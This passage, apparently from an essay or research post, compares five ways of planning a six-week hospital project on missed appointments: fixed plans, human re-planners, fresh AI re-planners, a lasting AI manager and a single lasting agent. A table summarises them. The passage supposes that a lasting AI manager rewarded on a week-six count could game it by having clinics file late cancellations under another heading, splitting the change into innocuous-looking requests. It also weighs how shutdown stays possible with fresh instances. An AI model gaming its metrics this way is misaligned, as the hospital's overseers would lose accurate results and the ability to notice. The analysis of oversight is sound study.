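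A fresh AI re-planner reads the same record and sees that the clinic is unusual, but the worker who took the receptionist's call has since left. The re-planner proposes comparing the clinic's location, staff, opening hours and letters with those of the other clinics, and a person approves. The comparison takes a week and points to the letters. Another instance reads the result and proposes contacting the printing firm. If the first line of the record is still "improve the prediction program", one of these instances may decide that the letters are outside its task.

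A lasting AI manager, which made the call itself, can send a worker to the printing firm at once. It does not know about the deleted dates, because it saw only the worker's note. If the hospital rewards it for reducing missed appointments in week six, it also has a reason to look for easier ways to lower the count, such as having clinics record late cancellations under another heading. Each worker would see only a reasonable request to change a form.

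A single lasting agent both made the call and deleted the 400 records, so it can connect the two and may have the answer within an hour. But it had already decided that the dates were typing errors, nobody else has looked at the data, and it would now have to put aside a program it has spent two weeks on.

| Arrangement | What persists | What the project loses | Who or what holds the distant aim |
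|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | The list of tasks and the record | Any response to the surprise | The person who wrote the plan |
| Human re-planner | The person, the record and the objective | Time, and details missing from the summaries | The person |
| Fresh AI re-planner | The record and the written objective | The receptionist's remark and anything else nobody wrote down | The person who set the objective, and the system as a whole |
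| Lasting AI manager | The manager's memory, the record and the objective | What only the workers saw, and a fresh view of the plan | The manager |
| Single lasting agent | The agent's memory of all the work | A fresh view of the data as well as the plan | The agent |

Only the last two arrangements need an AI system that runs for all six weeks and directs the work towards the result. If a new AI instance revises the plan each time, the system as a whole still directs the work towards the result, but the hospital can end the project by not starting another instance, and no instance has been rewarded for preventing that.

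The lasting manager is about a week faster than the fresh re-planner because of one remark. Most of that advantage would have disappeared if the worker who heard the remark had written it down. Researchers could find out how often real projects depend on such remarks by running the same projects under all five arrangements, with the same model and budget. Queen and colleagues compared roughly three of these arrangements, but their models and budgets differed.
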